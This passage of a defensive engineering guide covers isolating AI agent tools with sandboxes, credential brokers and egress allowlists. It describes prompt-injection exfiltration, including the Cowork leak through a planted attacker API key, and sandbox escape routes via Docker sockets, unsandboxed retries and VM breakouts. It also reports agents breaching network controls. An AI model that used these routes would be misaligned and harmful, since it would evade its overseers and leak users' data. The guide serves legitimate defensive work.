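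| `run_python` | `/usr` and copies of the documents in question | A results folder and its own `/tmp` | Everything else |
| `fetch_url` | Its code and the list of trusted certificates | Nothing | All documents |
| `crm_lookup` | Its code and the database's certificate | Nothing | All documents |

`crm_lookup` also needs a database password, which is safer outside the sandbox.

The main application still selects the documents for each job, because it tracks who has logged in. The operating system now enforces that selection, even if an attacker writes all of the tool's code.

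The main application could start job 4182 like this:

```
bwrap \
  --unshare-all --unshare-user --disable-userns \
  --die-with-parent --new-session --clearenv \
  --ro-bind /usr /usr \
  --symlink usr/lib64 /lib64 \
  --proc /proc --dev /dev \
  --size 104857600 --tmpfs /tmp \
  --ro-bind /srv/jobs/4182/in /in \
  --bind /srv/jobs/4182/out /out \
  --remount-ro / \
  --chdir /out \
  /usr/bin/python3 /in/script.py
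```

The command sets up the system folders as the sample command in bubblewrap's README does, by reusing the host's `/usr`. The first line gives the job its own namespaces, including a network namespace with no outside connection. `--clearenv` keeps the application's environment variables out of the job. The temporary folder can hold up to 100 MiB. The `--remount-ro` line makes the top of the tree read-only but leaves `/tmp` and `/out` writable.

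This assumes that nothing secret is stored under `/usr`, which is worth checking on a server where someone has installed software by hand. Some Python packages also need a file from `/etc`. The developers should mount only that file, since the rest of the folder may contain passwords.

Code in the job would get these results:

| Attempt | Result |
|---|---|
| Read `../payroll/salaries.csv` | File not found |
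| Change a contract in `/in` | Refused, because the mount is read-only |
| Leave a program in `/tmp` for the next job | The folder disappears when the job ends |
| Save a chart in `/out` | Succeeds |
| Copy a contract's full text into `/out` | Succeeds |

The operating system cannot distinguish between the last two attempts. A hijacked job can still disclose any document the application gave it, so the application should copy in only the documents needed to answer the question, even when the employee can access hundreds.

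## Which processes does the boundary cover, and how strong must it be?

The bubblewrap command for job 4182 confines one Python process and any programs it starts. Every other process on the server runs outside the sandbox, including the main application that launched the job. An attacker who can use one of those processes doesn't have to break the sandbox, so it makes sense to decide which processes the sandbox must cover before deciding how strong it must be.

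### Processes outside the boundary

GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, which writes code inside GitHub Actions, has a firewall that covers only the processes the agent starts through its Bash tool. According to GitHub, the firewall does not cover MCP servers or the setup steps that prepare the machine, and sophisticated attacks may bypass it.

The gap for MCP servers is more serious than the gap for setup steps. Setup steps usually finish before the model has read any untrusted text, so their main danger is a malicious package. An MCP server, however, takes arguments from the model throughout the session. If the server can fetch web pages, a hijacked model can use it to contact sites that the firewall would block.

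Claude Code's sandbox has similar gaps. It covers shell commands and their child processes, but the built-in tools for reading files and fetching pages follow the product's permission rules instead. Anthropic warns that denying a file to sandboxed commands doesn't stop the file-reading tool, and that the list of permitted domains doesn't limit the page-fetching tool. Local MCP servers and hooks (commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set points) have the user's full access.

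Users can also exempt commands from the sandbox by name. If they exempt `docker compose`, which starts containers described in a file, and that file is in the project folder, the agent can rewrite the file and then run the command with the user's full access. By default, Claude Code may also retry a failed command outside the sandbox, usually after a prompt or a classifier check. One setting turns these retries off.

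The document assistant could easily develop the same gaps. Suppose its developers have split the tools into separate processes, added a calendar through a local MCP server, and written a start-up script that installs Python packages. The host server also has a container manager, a background service that starts containers on request from other programs.

```
server
├── start-up script             installs packages, then exits
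├── main application            talks to the model, knows who has logged in
│   ├── read_file
│   ├── fetch_url
│   ├── crm_lookup
│   ├── calendar MCP server
│   └── run_python
│       └── programs that the code starts
└── container manager           runs with administrator rights
    └── containers it starts on request
```

| Process | Sandbox around `run_python` only | One sandbox per tool | One container around the application |
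|---|---|---|---|
| `run_python` and its child processes | Confined | Confined | Confined |
| `read_file`, `fetch_url`, `crm_lookup` | Outside | Confined | Confined |
| Calendar MCP server | Outside | Outside, unless the developers wrap it too | Confined |
| Main application | Outside | Outside | Confined |
| Start-up script | Outside | Outside | Confined only if it runs in the container |
| Containers started on request | Outside | Outside | Outside |

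A remote MCP server doesn't appear in the drawing because it runs on someone else's machine. The developers can control only the connection to it and what the assistant sends.

### Sockets that lead out of the sandbox

Like a network namespace, a sandbox covers a program's child processes but not the containers the program starts through Docker. The Docker daemon starts those containers outside the sandbox, usually in response to requests sent through a Unix socket. If sandboxed code can reach that socket, it can start a container that reads the host's disk, even if the code can't read the disk itself.

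Docker's *Advanced configurations* warns that an agent that can use the Docker socket has full access to a service with root-level privileges and may escape its sandbox. Pirch and colleagues encountered a harmless version of this problem when they monitored agents' processes. Containers that an agent launched appeared under Docker's service instead of under the agent, so the researchers had to track Docker's commands separately.

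Neither a network namespace nor a read-only mount, both described earlier, stops a program from connecting to a Unix socket that exists as a file. For example, a sample container from Anthropic sends all outside traffic through a proxy socket that is mounted read-only. To block access to a Unix socket, the sandbox must either leave it out of the filesystem that programs can see or use a filter that stops them from opening Unix sockets.

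On Linux, Claude Code's optional filter either blocks all Unix sockets or allows them all. Apache Magpie found that signed Git commits fail when the filter is on, because the program that holds the signing key is reachable only through a Unix socket. The only setting that fixes this also allows every other Unix socket.

If the document assistant needs a new container for each `run_python` job, the developers can put a small launcher service between the application and the container manager. The launcher accepts a job number and always uses the same container settings, so a hijacked application could start jobs but couldn't choose what they can access. A coding agent that has to build containers itself needs more freedom. Docker Sandboxes gives each agent a virtual machine with its own Docker service, so the agent's requests never reach the host's Docker service.

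### One sandbox or one per tool

A container around the whole application is hard to leave by accident, but its policy must permit everything that any tool needs, so `run_python` gets access to the database and the web. A separate sandbox for each tool allows narrower rules, but if a developer adds a tool and forgets to wrap it, that tool runs without a sandbox.

Pirch and colleagues tested examples of both designs. IronClaw runs each tool as WebAssembly, a portable code format whose runtime controls what a program can reach. Tools called through an MCP server bypass that runtime. NemoClaw puts an entire OpenClaw agent in a sandbox, which OpenClaw does not have by default. The researchers gave each attack three tries against agents running on an open-weight Qwen model.

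| Attack | OpenClaw | IronClaw | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five attacks on the host or the agent's own files | All succeeded | One succeeded | One succeeded |
| Fetching an arbitrary web page | Succeeded | Succeeded | Blocked |
| Reading another user's data | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded |

IronClaw let an attacker change its configuration, and NemoClaw leaked its system prompt. The results don't show which design is better, because the agents differ in many other ways. For instance, IronClaw lacks some of the features that the full set of 16 attacks relied on.

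The last row matters most for the document assistant. Every user's data was inside the same boundary, so it couldn't separate one user from another. A container around the whole assistant would have the same weakness unless each employee's job had its own view of the files.

Running all of Claude Code inside the boundary covers its file tools, hooks and MCP servers. But the process must then be allowed to write to its own configuration folder, which brings back the risk of planted settings. Anthropic advises denying writes to the paths from which Claude Code loads settings and, after unattended runs, reviewing any that were left writable.

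The two designs work well together, with a container around everything and a tighter sandbox around each tool inside it. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a process sandbox suited to the inner layer. An MCP server can use it to run each tool call in a child process with its own policy. Sandlock can also connect processes in a pipeline, so that one with access to private files but no network passes text to another with network access but no files. An attacker who hijacks the first process can still control what it sends, so the pipeline limits each process's access but doesn't make the text safe.

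### What has to fail

Any boundary fails if developers mount the wrong folder inside it or leave a powerful socket there. If the policy is correct, an attacker has to break the software that enforces it.

Code restricted by Bubblewrap, Landlock or an ordinary container still makes system calls to the host's kernel, which also enforces the restrictions, so a bug in how the kernel handles one of those calls can let the code escape. *Tracekit Box* (2026) points out that a kernel bug affects every container on the machine. Blocking unneeded system calls leaves fewer for an attacker to exploit. Docker's default profile blocks about 44 system calls, according to Anthropic.

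gVisor adds a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program between the container and the host and handles most system calls itself. An attacker has to break gVisor first, and then has only limited access to the real kernel.

A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel. An attacker who takes over that kernel controls the virtual machine but not the host. To reach the host, the attacker must also break the hypervisor or the software that simulates devices such as disks and displays. Firecracker, which Amazon uses for Lambda, runs small virtual machines called microVMs and simulates only a few devices, so there is less code to attack.

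Anthropic rates both gVisor and virtual machines as excellent when set up correctly, and says a virtual machine isn't automatically safer. Prasakis (2026), in *SideKernel*, considers microVMs stronger than containers but doesn't rank them against macOS's Seatbelt, because the ranking depends on the attacker one has in mind.

Recent models have made it riskier to rely on any of these boundaries alone. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes a tester who found that GPT-5.6-Cyber could break out of an off-the-shelf virtual machine. The tester blamed the amount of exposed software, such as the display. A server's microVM doesn't need a display, so it should be a harder target, though the test doesn't show how much harder. Choosing a weaker model for the document assistant wouldn't remove this risk, because an attacker could prepare an exploit with a stronger model and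 hide it in a PDF for the assistant to run.

The network controls can also fail first. Prasakis cites an incident in which an OpenAI agent found and chained several vulnerabilities to get past network controls and broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

At Anthropic, the mature software (the hypervisor, gVisor and the system-call filter) held, while the company's own proxy failed. That is a reason to be cautious about new tools such as Sandlock. Wang and Zheng ran ten checks of what Sandlock allows and denies, and all ten came out as intended, but this doesn't show that its rules would survive a determined attack.

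### What each boundary costs

The start-up times below are approximate figures from Wang and Zheng. They benchmarked only Sandlock and Docker, on a workstation with 8 GB of memory, so the other times are rough guides.

| Boundary | What must fail | Start-up | Main other cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandlock | Host kernel or Sandlock | 6 ms | Needs Linux 6.12 or later |
| bubblewrap | Host kernel | 30 ms | Little once running |
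| Docker container | Host kernel or Docker | 300 ms | Images to build and update |
| gVisor | gVisor, then usually the host kernel | 200 ms | Slow file access, some incompatible programs |
| Firecracker microVM | Hypervisor or simulated devices | 100 ms | Memory, and a server that supports virtualization |

A Firecracker microVM can start faster than a Docker container, so start-up time is a poor reason to choose the container's weaker boundary. Loading software usually takes much longer than creating the sandbox. In *Readie*, Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) timed a container with the large Python packages pandas, PyTorch and NLTK. When the server had no copy of the image, the container took 17.4 seconds to become ready, including 15.0 seconds to download and unpack the layer with those packages.

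With the packages already on disk and compiled, importing any one of them took 1.0 to 2.8 seconds. Restoring a snapshot of a sandbox that had already imported the package took 0.29 to 0.42 seconds. Larger snapshots take longer to restore:

restore time ≈ 0.32 s + 0.0031 s × size in MB

A 200 MB snapshot would therefore take about 0.94 seconds. That makes it practical to create a new sandbox for every `run_python` job, as long as the developers take the snapshot before any employee's document enters the sandbox.

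gVisor's running cost depends on what the code does. According to Anthropic, pure calculation runs at almost full speed, simple system calls take about twice as long, and work that constantly opens and closes files can be 10 to 200 times slower. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes healthcare agents running under gVisor on Kubernetes, gives a milder picture: sequential reads had 20–40% more overhead, and each new TCP connection took an extra 2 to 5 milliseconds. The model itself needed 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond, so users would hardly notice. The document assistant reads a few contracts per question and should be closer to the healthcare case. Importing Python packages opens many small files, however, and would probably suffer more.

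Firecracker itself adds less than 5 MiB of memory per virtual machine, but the guest's kernel and programs need memory too. *TenonAgent* (2026) reports tests of agents in Firecracker on hosts limited to 8, 12 or 16 GB. A baseline that didn't adapt to memory pressure succeeded in 20–70% of attempts, because the machines ran out of memory. The simplest protection is to limit each job's memory and queue jobs that don't fit. With a 2 GB limit per job, a 16 GB server can run seven jobs at once and leave 2 GB for everything else.

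Compatibility problems with microVMs tend to appear where the guest meets the host. Prasakis tested five microVMs on a Mac, including SideKernel, which Prasakis built. In all five, programs in the guest received no notification when someone edited a shared file on the host. Two also lost file permissions across the boundary. In an informal survey for the same study, eight of 33 current and former users of various kinds of sandboxes reported trouble with networking, eight with having to set everything up again, and seven with sharing files. Only four complained of slowness. A server application avoids many of these problems because its developers prepare one environment in advance and use it for every job.

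### Anthropic's three architectures

Anthropic uses a different boundary for each of its main agent products. The choice depends on whose machine the code runs on and whether the user can judge what the code does.

Code execution in claude.ai runs in gVisor containers. Many customers share the servers, so an escape could expose other people's data.

On developers' own computers, Claude Code uses bubblewrap or Seatbelt, which start quickly enough for the agent's many short commands. The sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%. Its weak point is the process outside it that controls whether each command runs in the sandbox. A persuasive injected prompt or a careless approval can make that process run a command unsandboxed.

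Cowork, which is for office workers, uses a virtual machine. In the first version, the agent loop (the part that exchanges messages with the model and carries out its tool calls) also ran inside it. No process outside the virtual machine could grant an exception.

In that version, Cowork became unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the agent loop onto the host and left code execution inside the virtual machine. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview*, file and web tools now keep working during such a failure, while commands return a message that the workspace is unavailable.

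Local MCP servers were also moved out of the virtual machine. They were hard to audit there, and updates to the machine could break their dependencies. Some also needed a database or another program on the host, so they had to run on the host. Administrators can switch off local MCP servers on the devices they manage.

Anthropic says moving Cowork's agent loop to the host had minimal effect on security, because the virtual machine still confines all the code the agent runs. That is fair for code, but reading files in connected folders and fetching web pages now happen on the host, where an application-level permission system controls them. A bug in that system could expose files that were inaccessible from the original virtual machine. The move made Cowork more reliable but left a coverage gap much like Claude Code's.

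The document assistant should make a similar split, with `run_python` inside the stronger boundary and the main application outside it. The application can then show the employee what went wrong if a job's sandbox fails to start. The application also needs its own ordinary container, which Cowork's agent loop doesn't have.

### Activity that security software can't see

Many companies install endpoint detection software, which monitors the processes on each computer for signs of an attack. When a program runs in a virtual machine, this software can detect the hypervisor process but can't monitor what happens inside it. Companies considering Cowork raised this problem with Anthropic, which now lets administrators export event logs. The logs arrive after the fact, so they don't replace live monitoring.

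It is less clear what else administrators can see. Anthropic's support page says that audit logs and the Compliance API don't capture Cowork activity. *Securing Claude Cowork*, a guide from the security company Harmonic Security, says enterprise administrators can now read transcripts of local sessions through that API. A transcript would show what the agent asked for, but perhaps not every process its code started.

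Server developers control the virtual machine's contents, so they can install monitoring software inside it. Code that takes over the virtual machine could switch that software off or feed it false data. The proxy's log is harder to tamper with because the proxy runs outside the virtual machine, and it records every connection the job attempts through the proxy. Together, the two logs give a reasonable picture of the job's activity. If a job's internal log stops while its connections continue, the job is worth investigating.

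### Choosing for the document assistant

`run_python` needs the strongest boundary because an attacker may write all of the code it runs. gVisor is the easier choice if the company already runs containers, and a microVM is a good choice if the server supports virtualization. A cheaper option is running the jobs in ordinary containers on a separate small server that holds no credentials and has no route to the internal network. An escape would then expose only the other jobs on that server.

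`read_file` runs fixed code, but it opens files from strangers, and a bug in a PDF library could let one of those files take control of the process. If the developers have already set up gVisor for `run_python`, they should use it for `read_file` too. `fetch_url` and `crm_lookup` can run in ordinary containers with narrow network rules, as long as `fetch_url` only downloads text and doesn't run a page's scripts. A tool that opens pages in a full browser runs code written by strangers, so it belongs behind the same boundary as `run_python`.

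## How can tools use credentials that a hijacked agent cannot steal?

`run_python` works without a password, but `crm_lookup` needs one for the customer database, and the calendar server needs access to employees' calendars. If a tool's credential is in its environment or files, code that takes over the tool can copy it, however strong the sandbox is. Developers can limit the damage by giving each tool a credential that permits very little. They can also prevent the copying by keeping the credential in a credential broker outside the sandbox, which attaches it to permitted requests.

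### One shared account or a credential for each tool

The document assistant originally ran under one service account that had every password and cloud permission any tool needed. The table compares that arrangement with one that uses separate credentials and a separate process for each tool. The comparison assumes that a hijacked model chooses the tools' arguments and writes the code for `run_python`, and that no filter or network rule stops it.

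| Tool | Minimum right | Attacker's gain with a shared account | Attacker's gain with separate credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| `crm_lookup` | Read a few columns of one table | Any record in the database, to read, change or delete if the tool accepts free-form queries | Those columns |
| `read_file` | Read the current employee's documents | Every upload, and any settings file that contains passwords | That employee's documents |
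| `fetch_url` | None | The server's cloud credentials, if the metadata service answers | Web pages |
| `run_python` | None | Every password in the process's environment | The documents in the job |
| Calendar server | Read the current employee's calendar | Every employee's calendar | That employee's calendar |

`fetch_url` and `run_python` need no credential, so the developers can give them none. The main application keeps the key for the language model, since no other process calls the model.

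### Scope, lifetime and revocation

In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, an administrator could create the account for `crm_lookup` like this, then set its password separately:

```sql
CREATE ROLE crm_lookup LOGIN;
GRANT SELECT (id, name, account_manager, renewal_date)
  ON customers TO crm_lookup;
```

This account can't change customer records or read any other column of the table. It can still read those four columns for every customer, so another layer has to limit how many records it reads.

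A short lifetime limits how long a stolen credential is useful. A ten-minute token stolen at a random moment has five minutes left on average. A program can copy a small database in less time than that, so the short lifetime mainly stops the thief from coming back later. A short lifetime achieves little if hijacked code can request a new token, as it can from a metadata service.

Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) describes one way to issue very short-lived access tokens. The sandbox receives a signed token that only proves its identity and exchanges it for an access token. When the job ends, the platform can invalidate the identity token. Many outside services don't support this exchange, so a company may have to build the exchange itself.

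Separate credentials also let an administrator revoke one without stopping the other tools. Anthropic gives each Cowork virtual machine a token with reduced rights for that session, and revoking it leaves the user's own login intact. But OpenAI warns that deleting a credential from a vault, its store for agents' secrets, does not revoke the token at the service that issued it or stop a running session. An administrator responding to a theft should therefore revoke the token at the issuing service and end any affected sessions.

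Anthropic decided that narrowly scoped credentials weren't enough for its own hosted agents. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that Claude's code originally ran in the same container as the credentials, so an injected instruction only had to make the model read its own environment. An attacker with the stolen tokens could then start new, unrestricted sessions. Narrower tokens would have relied on a guess about what an increasingly capable model couldn't do with them, so Anthropic moved the tokens out of the sandbox's reach. Narrow scope is still necessary, because a hijacked tool can use a credential without being able to read it.

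### Keeping one tool's secrets from another

Running tools in separate processes doesn't automatically separate their secrets. A child process normally inherits its parent's environment variables, so the main application must clear them before starting a tool. Each tool also needs its own account or its own `/proc` so that it can't read another tool's variables there.

Developers should also keep passwords out of the command that starts a tool. Docker's *Manage credentials* warns that a secret written there can end up in the shell's history and in the list of running processes. A file that only the tool's account can read is safer, but code inside the tool can still read the password, a problem that a broker solves.

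### Acting with the employee's rights

A read-only calendar credential that covers the whole company can still expose the chief executive's appointments to a new employee. Ideally, the tool can do only what both its own policy and the employee's permissions allow. An employee who is allowed to edit customer records would then get read-only access through `crm_lookup`, and one who isn't allowed to view a customer would get no access to that customer's records.

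LangChain applies this rule when code in its hosted LangSmith sandboxes calls the LangSmith API. The sandbox can inherit the caller's permissions or receive a shorter list. The caller's current permissions cap every request, so the sandbox loses a permission as soon as the caller does. The caller can't delegate administrative permissions, and the sandbox can't pass its access on to another sandbox.

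For other services, LangSmith's proxy can call the developer's own endpoint and receive a credential for a particular user. The proxy's request identifies the sandbox and usually the user who created it, but it omits the user if the application created the sandbox with a service key. A server application like the document assistant would probably use a service key, so its developers would have to record which employee each sandbox belongs to. They should take the employee's identity from the login session, since a hijacked model could put any name in a tool's arguments.

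Anthropic considers it an open question whether an agent should have its own identity or inherit the user's permissions, and the answer may be a blend of the two. When an employee asks the document assistant a question, the employee's permissions are the better starting point. Overnight jobs run with no employee present, so they need their own account with few permissions.

### How a credential broker handles a request

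Most brokers are egress proxies with access to a store of secrets. The production system that simedw describes puts placeholder keys in the sandbox, because some libraries crash at startup without a key. It also gives each run a short-lived signed token that identifies the customer and the run's rights.

Suppose the document assistant used a similar broker for the calendar server, which has to look up an employee's next meeting.

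1. The main application starts the job with a placeholder for the calendar key and a run token tied to the employee.
2. The calendar server asks the broker to connect to `calendar.example`. The run token accompanies this request.
3. The broker verifies the token's signature and expiry, checks that this run may contact the host, and refuses the connection if the name resolves to an internal address.
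4. It decrypts the request and checks the method and path.
5. It fetches the employee's real calendar token from the store and substitutes it for the placeholder.
6. It sends the request to the calendar service over a new encrypted connection and returns the response.

```
to the broker         CONNECT calendar.example:443    run token
inside the tunnel     GET /v1/events                  placeholder
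to the calendar       GET /v1/events                  employee's real token
```

A hijacked calendar server can read the placeholder, which is useless elsewhere, and the run token. As simedw acknowledges, the run token isn't hidden from the agent. It is of limited use to a thief because it expires soon and works only at the broker. The broker could also accept each run token only from the sandbox that received it, which would stop one job from using another job's token.

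A custom tool can do the same work without decrypting traffic. In the version Anthropic describes, the agent calls a tool, and a service outside the sandbox makes the authenticated request. The agent handles only the tool's inputs and outputs. A custom tool works well for a few fixed operations, while a proxy is better suited to existing programs that call many web services.

### Which requests should receive the secret

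Permission to contact a host and permission to send it a secret should be separate. OpenAI keeps two lists for its hosted sandboxes, one of domains the sandbox may contact and another of exact hostnames that may receive a particular credential. Claude Code has a similar pair of lists, but Anthropic warns that a masked credential without its own list can go to any allowed domain if a request to that domain contains the credential's placeholder. Claude's platform has an equivalent "unrestricted" setting, and according to Anthropic, the environment's network policy is then the only limit on where the secret can go. If a developer later allows a new site for another purpose, that site could also receive the secret.

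If a broker replaced placeholders anywhere in a request, hostile code could post one as a comment on a permitted site, then read back the real secret. Docker replaces custom placeholders only in specified request headers, not in the body. The service may also reveal a secret, for example in an error message that repeats the request's headers. Docker's proxy looks for custom secrets in responses and masks them, but it can miss one that the service has split up or transformed, and it doesn't inspect WebSocket messages.

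A rule that adds credentials to some requests does not necessarily block the others. In Vercel's *Sandbox firewall*, a rule can attach a key only to POST requests under `/v1/`, but other requests to the same domain still go through without the key. Blocking them requires a final rule that rejects everything the earlier rules didn't match. This matters because hostile code can supply its own key, as happened in the Cowork leak.

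### Requests that a placeholder can't complete

Replacing a header works when the request contains the secret itself. Some services expect the program to calculate a signature with the secret, and a signature made with a placeholder is invalid. AWS requires such signatures, so LangSmith's proxy signs AWS requests itself. Claude Code's proxy can re-sign ordinary AWS requests but not streaming uploads or presigned URLs. For other signing tasks, OpenAI advises keeping the secret in the application and offering the operation as a tool.

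Docker forwards SSH signing requests to a program on the host, so code in the sandbox can obtain signatures but can't copy the private key.

Databases are the more important gap for the document assistant. LangSmith passes PostgreSQL connections through unchanged, and Vercel doesn't attach credentials to them either, so the client would need the real password inside the sandbox. The better design splits `crm_lookup` in two. The part the model calls holds no password and sends a customer number to a small lookup service. That service runs under its own account on another machine, holds the password and runs one fixed query. This design also solves the problem that the database driver ignores the egress proxy.

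### Secrets needed only during setup

Some secrets are needed only during setup, before the agent starts. OpenAI's cloud version of Codex makes secrets available only during setup and removes them before the agent phase. A password for a company's private package index can be handled the same way, because `run_python` needs the installed packages but not the password.

During setup, an installer may write the password into a settings file or a log, so the developers should search the finished environment for copies before using it. If they start jobs from a snapshot, they must remove the password before taking the snapshot, or every job may receive a copy.

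Docker's proxy can also limit a credential to the installation phase. Before the agent starts, the proxy stops attaching credentials to requests to installation-only domains. But if any credential for the agent's phase uses the same domain, the proxy can still attach credentials to requests to that domain, even when the two credentials belong to differently named services.

### Brokers in current products

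Several companies now offer brokers with their sandboxes. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes one for its hosted agents, and Alibaba Cloud's *Outbound request header transformation* describes placeholder replacement at the company's proxy. The products differ in how precisely their rules can select requests and how quickly they start using a replacement secret.

| Product | What a credential rule can match | When a replacement secret takes effect |
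|---|---|---|
| LangChain's LangSmith | Host, path and headers | When a developer reapplies the proxy settings |
| OpenAI's Agents API | Exact hostname | In a new session |
| Anthropic's Managed Agents | Domain | On the next call |
| Vercel's Sandbox | Domain, path, method, query and headers | When a developer updates the policy, without a restart |
| Cloudflare's Sandboxes | Anything the developer can check in JavaScript | On the next request, if the code looks up the secret each time |
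| Docker's Sandboxes | Domain and header | Without a restart, though secrets from an outside store may stay cached for 55 minutes |

These features generally work only in the supplier's own sandboxes. OpenAI's placeholders, for instance, don't work in sandboxes that customers host or in tools that the customer's application runs. A company that runs LangChain on its own server would need to build a broker, perhaps from an existing proxy. simedw's system uses mitmproxy, and Anthropic suggests Envoy, which has a filter for adding credentials.

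A broker also doesn't necessarily restrict network access. Vercel permits the whole public internet by default, and LangSmith permits any public hostname unless the developer or the organisation's policy restricts it. Developers should therefore check the network settings even when no secret enters the sandbox.

### Preventing theft doesn't prevent misuse

Tuttle (2026) explains in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* that an ordinary key in an environment variable is dangerous because any program in the sandbox can copy it to another machine, where an attacker can use it long after the sandbox stops. Loganathan (2026) argues in *How Auth Proxy secures network access for LangSmith agent sandboxes* that a broker gives the agent "the effect of the credential" without giving it the credential itself.

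The broker's actions can still do harm. If the broker is allowed to delete calendar entries, a hijacked calendar server can make it delete them. The documentation for dvergr, a software library for agents, calls this remaining risk "use-not-read". Tuttle advises giving brokered credentials only the rights that the task needs.

If the lookup service returns at most 20 customers per job, a hijacked job could disclose up to 20 records. A thief with the database password could read the permitted columns for every customer, from any machine with a route to the database, until someone revoked the password. The broker or lookup service can therefore reduce misuse as well as theft, provided it limits what each job can request.

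LangChain warns that mounting Amazon storage as read-only stops writes through the filesystem but not through Amazon's API. If the proxy's AWS role permits writes through the API, code in the sandbox can make them.

A hijacked agent that can only misuse a credential can still steal a new one if the first is allowed to create others. The service would return the new key in an ordinary response, and hostile code could copy it. LangSmith's proxy signs requests to AWS's identity services as well as its storage, so the sandbox's role should not be allowed to create keys or take on another role.

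### The broker as a target

TRM Labs assumes that the sandbox will eventually fail, so the credential should never be inside it. This helps less if the attacker escapes onto the machine where the broker runs, as could happen when Docker's broker runs on the user's own computer. A company running the document assistant can instead put its broker on a separate machine.

On desktops, Cowork leaves credentials in the host's keychain, the operating system's protected password store, but servers often have no such store. Docker then falls back to a file that any process with permission to read it can use. A server broker should normally get secrets from a dedicated secrets manager, under an identity that can fetch only the ones its tools need. An attacker who takes over the broker could still use all of those secrets, so a particularly powerful credential may need its own broker.

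Anyone who can change the broker's rules can direct a secret to a different host. Claude Code therefore ignores masking rules in a project's own settings, which an outsider may have written. LangSmith signs the requests it sends to a developer's credential endpoint, and the endpoint should verify those signatures before returning a token. If the endpoint fails, LangSmith rejects the sandbox's request. This is the safe choice, but a broker outage can then stop every tool that depends on the broker.

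### Services with coarse permissions

Some services offer only one kind of key, with permission to do everything. Cloudflare suggests having the proxy restrict how such a key is used. For example, if a contract-signing service's only key can read, send and delete documents, the proxy could attach it only to GET requests for documents and reject all other requests.

How well rules based on method and path work depends on the service's design. LangSmith's path patterns, for example, can't contain a wildcard in the middle, so a rule that matches every customer's invoices at `/customers/<number>/invoices` also matches the rest of each customer's record. Services that use GraphQL, a query language for APIs, often accept reads and changes at the same address, so a rule can't allow reads without also allowing changes.

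For such services, a small wrapper like the customer lookup service is safer, because the model can supply a document number but can't compose the request. The company has to maintain the wrapper and add code for each new operation. If that is too much work, the company can set up a separate account at the service with only the documents the assistant needs, which limits the damage a hijacked assistant can do with the unrestricted key.

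## How can data still leave when every rule holds?

A credential broker keeps the company's keys away from hostile code, but that code can include an attacker's key. In Claude Cowork, files reached the attacker's account this way, through Anthropic's own API. The virtual machine didn't fail, and the egress proxy correctly let the traffic through because the API was on its allowlist.

### The Claude Cowork leak

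Cowork has to call Anthropic's API to work, so `api.anthropic.com` was on its allowlist. The same API stores files for anyone with an Anthropic developer account. *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, which the security company PromptArmor published two days after Cowork's release in January 2026, showed how an attacker could use this to steal files. In the demonstration, a user gave Cowork a folder of confidential property documents and a file from elsewhere that contained hidden instructions and the attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions and used the key to upload a loan estimate. The proxy let the request through because the hostname was on its list, and the document ended up in the attacker's account.

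Nobody had to approve any step. The demonstration used Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, but in a separate test the stronger Opus 4.5 also sent customer records to an attacker's account. Each attack is reported as a single success, which doesn't show how often it would work. A more resistant model makes the upload less likely, but the proxy would still permit it.

Anthropic already knew of the weakness. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, describes the same leak from claude.ai's code execution in October 2025. Anthropic closed Rehberger's report after an hour as a model safety issue outside the scope of its reporting programme, but confirmed five days later that such reports were in scope. Rehberger had used the default network setting, "Package managers only". The first domain on its list was Anthropic's API, which an administrator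 would be unlikely to guess from the setting's name.

Anthropic fixed the leak in Cowork by adding a proxy inside the virtual machine. The proxy decrypts traffic to the API and passes only requests that carry the virtual machine's session token, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's key. It also blocks headers that would make the API fetch something from another address, which hostile code might have used to contact an unlisted server through a permitted one.

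Checking the account is safer than blocking file uploads. If Anthropic had blocked only uploads, an attacker could still have used their own key to send data through the chat API. Rehberger first considered that route, but preferred uploads because they could carry up to 30 MB at a time.

Anthropic's servers couldn't make this check because requests from Cowork look the same as requests from any other customer. A proxy inside the virtual machine can make it, but code that gains administrator rights there could presumably tamper with the proxy. A company running its own server can put the check in a broker outside the sandbox, if the broker can match each connection to the sandbox it came from.

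Anthropic now suggests treating each allowlist entry as a "capability grant", because permitting a domain permits every function that a caller can reach there. It had previously thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations. The document assistant's sample policy let every tool reach the model provider's API, although only the main application calls the model. Once the tools run in separate processes, the entry for that API belongs only in the main application's policy.

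### Auditing an allowlist

Anthropic's conclusion suggests four questions to ask before permitting a domain:

- Can strangers hold accounts there?
- Can a caller upload data? Publishing a package, posting a comment and filling in a form all count.
- Does the service fetch addresses for its callers?
- Does it redirect callers to other sites?

Data can leave through an allowed domain if strangers have accounts there and callers can upload data to it. It can also leave through a service that fetches any address it receives, even if the service has no accounts, because the address can contain the data.

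An egress proxy reduces the risk from redirects because a program has to open a new connection to follow one, and the proxy checks that connection too. The risk is greater when another component follows the redirect, such as a separate fetching service with looser rules. Redirects can also lead developers to widen the allowlist, since a download from a permitted site may fail until they add a second host.

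| Service | Strangers hold accounts | Accepts uploads | Fetches addresses | Redirects | A narrower rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code host | Yes | Code, snippets, comments | Sometimes, for imports and webhooks | Often, for downloads | Read-only access to the company's own repositories |
| Package registry | Yes | Packages | Rarely, but a private caching proxy does so by design | Sometimes | Access during setup only |
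| Object store | Yes | Files | Some can copy from a web address | Sometimes | One named bucket |
| Model API | Yes | Prompts and files | Often, for images and web pages | Rarely | Only the company's own key |

Package registries accept uploads as well as downloads. PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026) points out that anyone with a free account can publish to npm, the main registry for JavaScript, so a hijacked agent could publish confidential data as a package. A code host can also receive stolen data, and an attacker can use it to send the agent further instructions. Coding agents can rarely work without a code host. GitHub, for example, always lets its Copilot agent contact the hosts it uses to work with GitHub. The document assistant doesn't need code hosts, so its allowlist can omit them.

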